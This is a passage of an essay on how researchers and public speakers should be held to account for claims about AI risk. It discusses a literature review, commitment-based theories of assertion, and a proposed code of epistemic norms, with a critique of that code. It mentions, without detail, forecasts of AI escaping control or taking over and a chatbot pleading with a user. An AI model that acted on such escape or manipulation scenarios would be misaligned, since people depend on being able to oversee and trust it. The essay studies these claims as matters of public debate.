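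Lower standards have dangers too. In Planned Obsolescence, a writer who is seriously worried about AI sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor on this question. The post compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative. The writer suspects that looser standards would sooner bring vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation, but also thinks the present standards might get people killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. For example, a METR trial found that early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down a little. When METR tried to test late-2025 tools, the design broke down because programmers left the study or changed their tasks to avoid having to work without AI.

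The post concludes that "speculative" should describe a claim without dismissing it. That is also a good rule for public speech, but only if speakers apply the label to their own claims. Bareis and colleagues looked for this in the academic literature. They searched two databases in September 2024 and found 81 papers that met their criteria, and at least two of them read each one. They found many bold claims with little support, including calculations of when AI would escape control and how likely that was. Some authors assumed that machines would eventually become conscious without explaining how. Almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions on which such a future depends.

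The review is careful, but the reviewers didn't score the papers, so there is no figure for how many fell short. It also covers only peer-reviewed articles, while much of the argument about AI risk takes place in books and online. The last complaint applies better to some papers than to others. A researcher who predicts that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date ought to discuss the supply of chips, but one who asks what goals it would have can reasonably leave that out. The review gives readers reason to ask what supports a claim, as they should with both Soares's 77% and Thorstad's 0.00002%, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

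### Answering challenges and taking things back

Vague claims can't be scored for accuracy, but the people who make them can still be held to account. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. The speaker allows others to rely on the claim and repeat it, and undertakes to justify it if asked. John MacFarlane adds that a speaker must withdraw an assertion once somebody shows that it is untrue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts accounts that define assertion by the speaker's relation to the hearer with those, like the knowledge norm, that focus on the speaker's relation to what she asserts. Commitment accounts are mostly about what happens after an assertion is made.

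This suits claims about extinction, because no one needs to wait for the outcome. If Häggström says that advanced AI may have goals unlike ours, a critic can ask today why training wouldn't prevent it. Häggström must then give a reason or withdraw the claim, and if he withdraws it, he must also give up his conclusion unless he finds other support for it. Someone who says only "10%" can be asked for reasons too, but he hasn't committed to any particular reason, so he can give up one after another and keep the number.

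Jensen Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and Hinton named one that had come true. On MacFarlane's account, Huang must now either answer that example or make a smaller claim, such as "most of them". Hinton met part of the same kind of obligation for his own claim about radiologists when he admitted that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing. By Gerken's norm, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to wait nine months before explaining their claim about restrictions, but on Brandom's view they had to give their reasons only when somebody properly asked.

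Withdrawing a claim doesn't mean admitting a fault, as the example of the park ranger with the out-of-date notice shows. Revising a probability doesn't even require withdrawing the earlier one. Carlsmith could raise his estimate from 5% to 10% without disowning the first figure, which may have been right for the evidence he had. But if someone had refuted one of his premises, he would have had to withdraw it.

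Commitments have weaknesses that scores don't. A well-known researcher can't answer every stranger, and a hostile critic can demand justification endlessly, as tobacco companies did to scientists who studied smoking. Brandom answers that a claim stands by default, so a challenger also needs some reason for doubt. But there is still no referee to decide when an answer is good enough, and a fluent speaker may satisfy an audience with a bad one. People can also be willing to defend a claim without having good grounds for it, as might be true of the programmer who spent a night with a pleading chatbot.

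A written record would help with most of this. A researcher could keep a public page listing her main claims, the best objections to each, her replies, and any claims she has withdrawn. She would need to answer each objection only once, and journalists could see whether she had ever changed her position. A researcher on either side of the debate who has made public claims for ten years without withdrawing any is either extraordinarily accurate or ignoring objections.

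### A proposed code

Researchers could also write such duties into a code. In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed one in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. His code covers only published research and the records behind it, so the third column below adapts it to public speech.

| Principle | What it requires of researchers | What a public speaker could do |
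|---|---|---|
| Radical transparency | Register hypotheses in advance, and release code, data and models unless this would be dangerous | Name the study behind a claim, and say if some of the evidence is secret |
| Comprehensive integrity | Report all results, including disappointing ones, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest | Mention the results that point the other way, and say who pays her |
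| Evidence-proportional claims | Match the strength of each claim to its support | The same |
| Reproducibility and adversarial verification | Have an independent team try to break any major safety claim | Say whether outsiders have checked it |
| Stewardship of data and models | Keep dated versions that others can find and reuse | Keep old statements online after changing her mind |
| Institutionalised scepticism | Invite attacks, and publish the critiques beside the paper | Direct people to her best critic |
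| Reflexive uncertainty accounting | Keep a list of unknowns and update it | Say what would change her mind |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label conjecture clearly, and look for bias | The same |

Navaie asks little of exploratory work beyond clear labels, a short list of uncertainties and a statement of interests, but claims that would justify releasing a model or making a policy have to satisfy all eight principles. He accepts that some findings are too dangerous to publish, and says a named committee should then record publicly that something has been withheld, why, and when it will reconsider. Researchers inside AI companies could adopt a version of this. An employee who says "I've seen results that worry me, and I can't discuss them" gives the public very little to assess. She could add what kind of results they are, who decided to withhold them, and when that person will reconsider.

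The evidence that the code works is thin, as Navaie admits. He and his collaborators scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second person scored three of them, and 83% of the scores matched. Agreement was 0.79 out of 1 on a stricter measure that allows for chance, which is good but based on only 24 scores. In a separate pilot of ten papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Nobody has yet tested whether following the code makes research more reliable.

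The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in one table and "decision relevance" in the scoring guide, and those are different demands. Navaie writes that the papers scored near zero on independent verification in every group, but his own table gives three of the four groups scores between 0.75 and 1. Readers will, and should, check for such errors when someone proposes a code under which researchers match their claims to evidence.

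The grading by stakes is hard to apply to public speech. When Christiano tells Dwarkesh Patel that companies should pause work on better algorithms, his claim is meant to justify a policy, so it would fall into the strictest class. But no independent team can replicate an AI takeover. Read literally, the code would stop him from offering his forecast in support of a law, and it would also stop Narayanan and Kapoor from arguing that the law would do harm. Researchers making such claims can still follow the parts of the code that need no experiment, such as disclosing interests, marking conjecture and saying what would change their minds.

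Two details in the scoring guide would especially help speakers. Researchers should state what a claim does *not* imply and when people should stop relying on it. A company spokesman might say, "Our tests found that this model can't run a cyberattack without expert help. That doesn't cover models trained further by other people, and we'll withdraw the statement if anyone gets past our safeguards." He has given no probability, but critics still know what evidence would count against his claim.

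Navaie expects few laboratories to adopt the code on their own, since rivals who ignored it would move faster. He suggests that conferences require it for acceptance, that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and that regulators build parts of it into their rules. Public speech has no equivalent of a conference that can reject a paper. Interviewers come closest, and they could ask speakers for the weakest premise in their argument and what would change their minds before asking for a p(doom).
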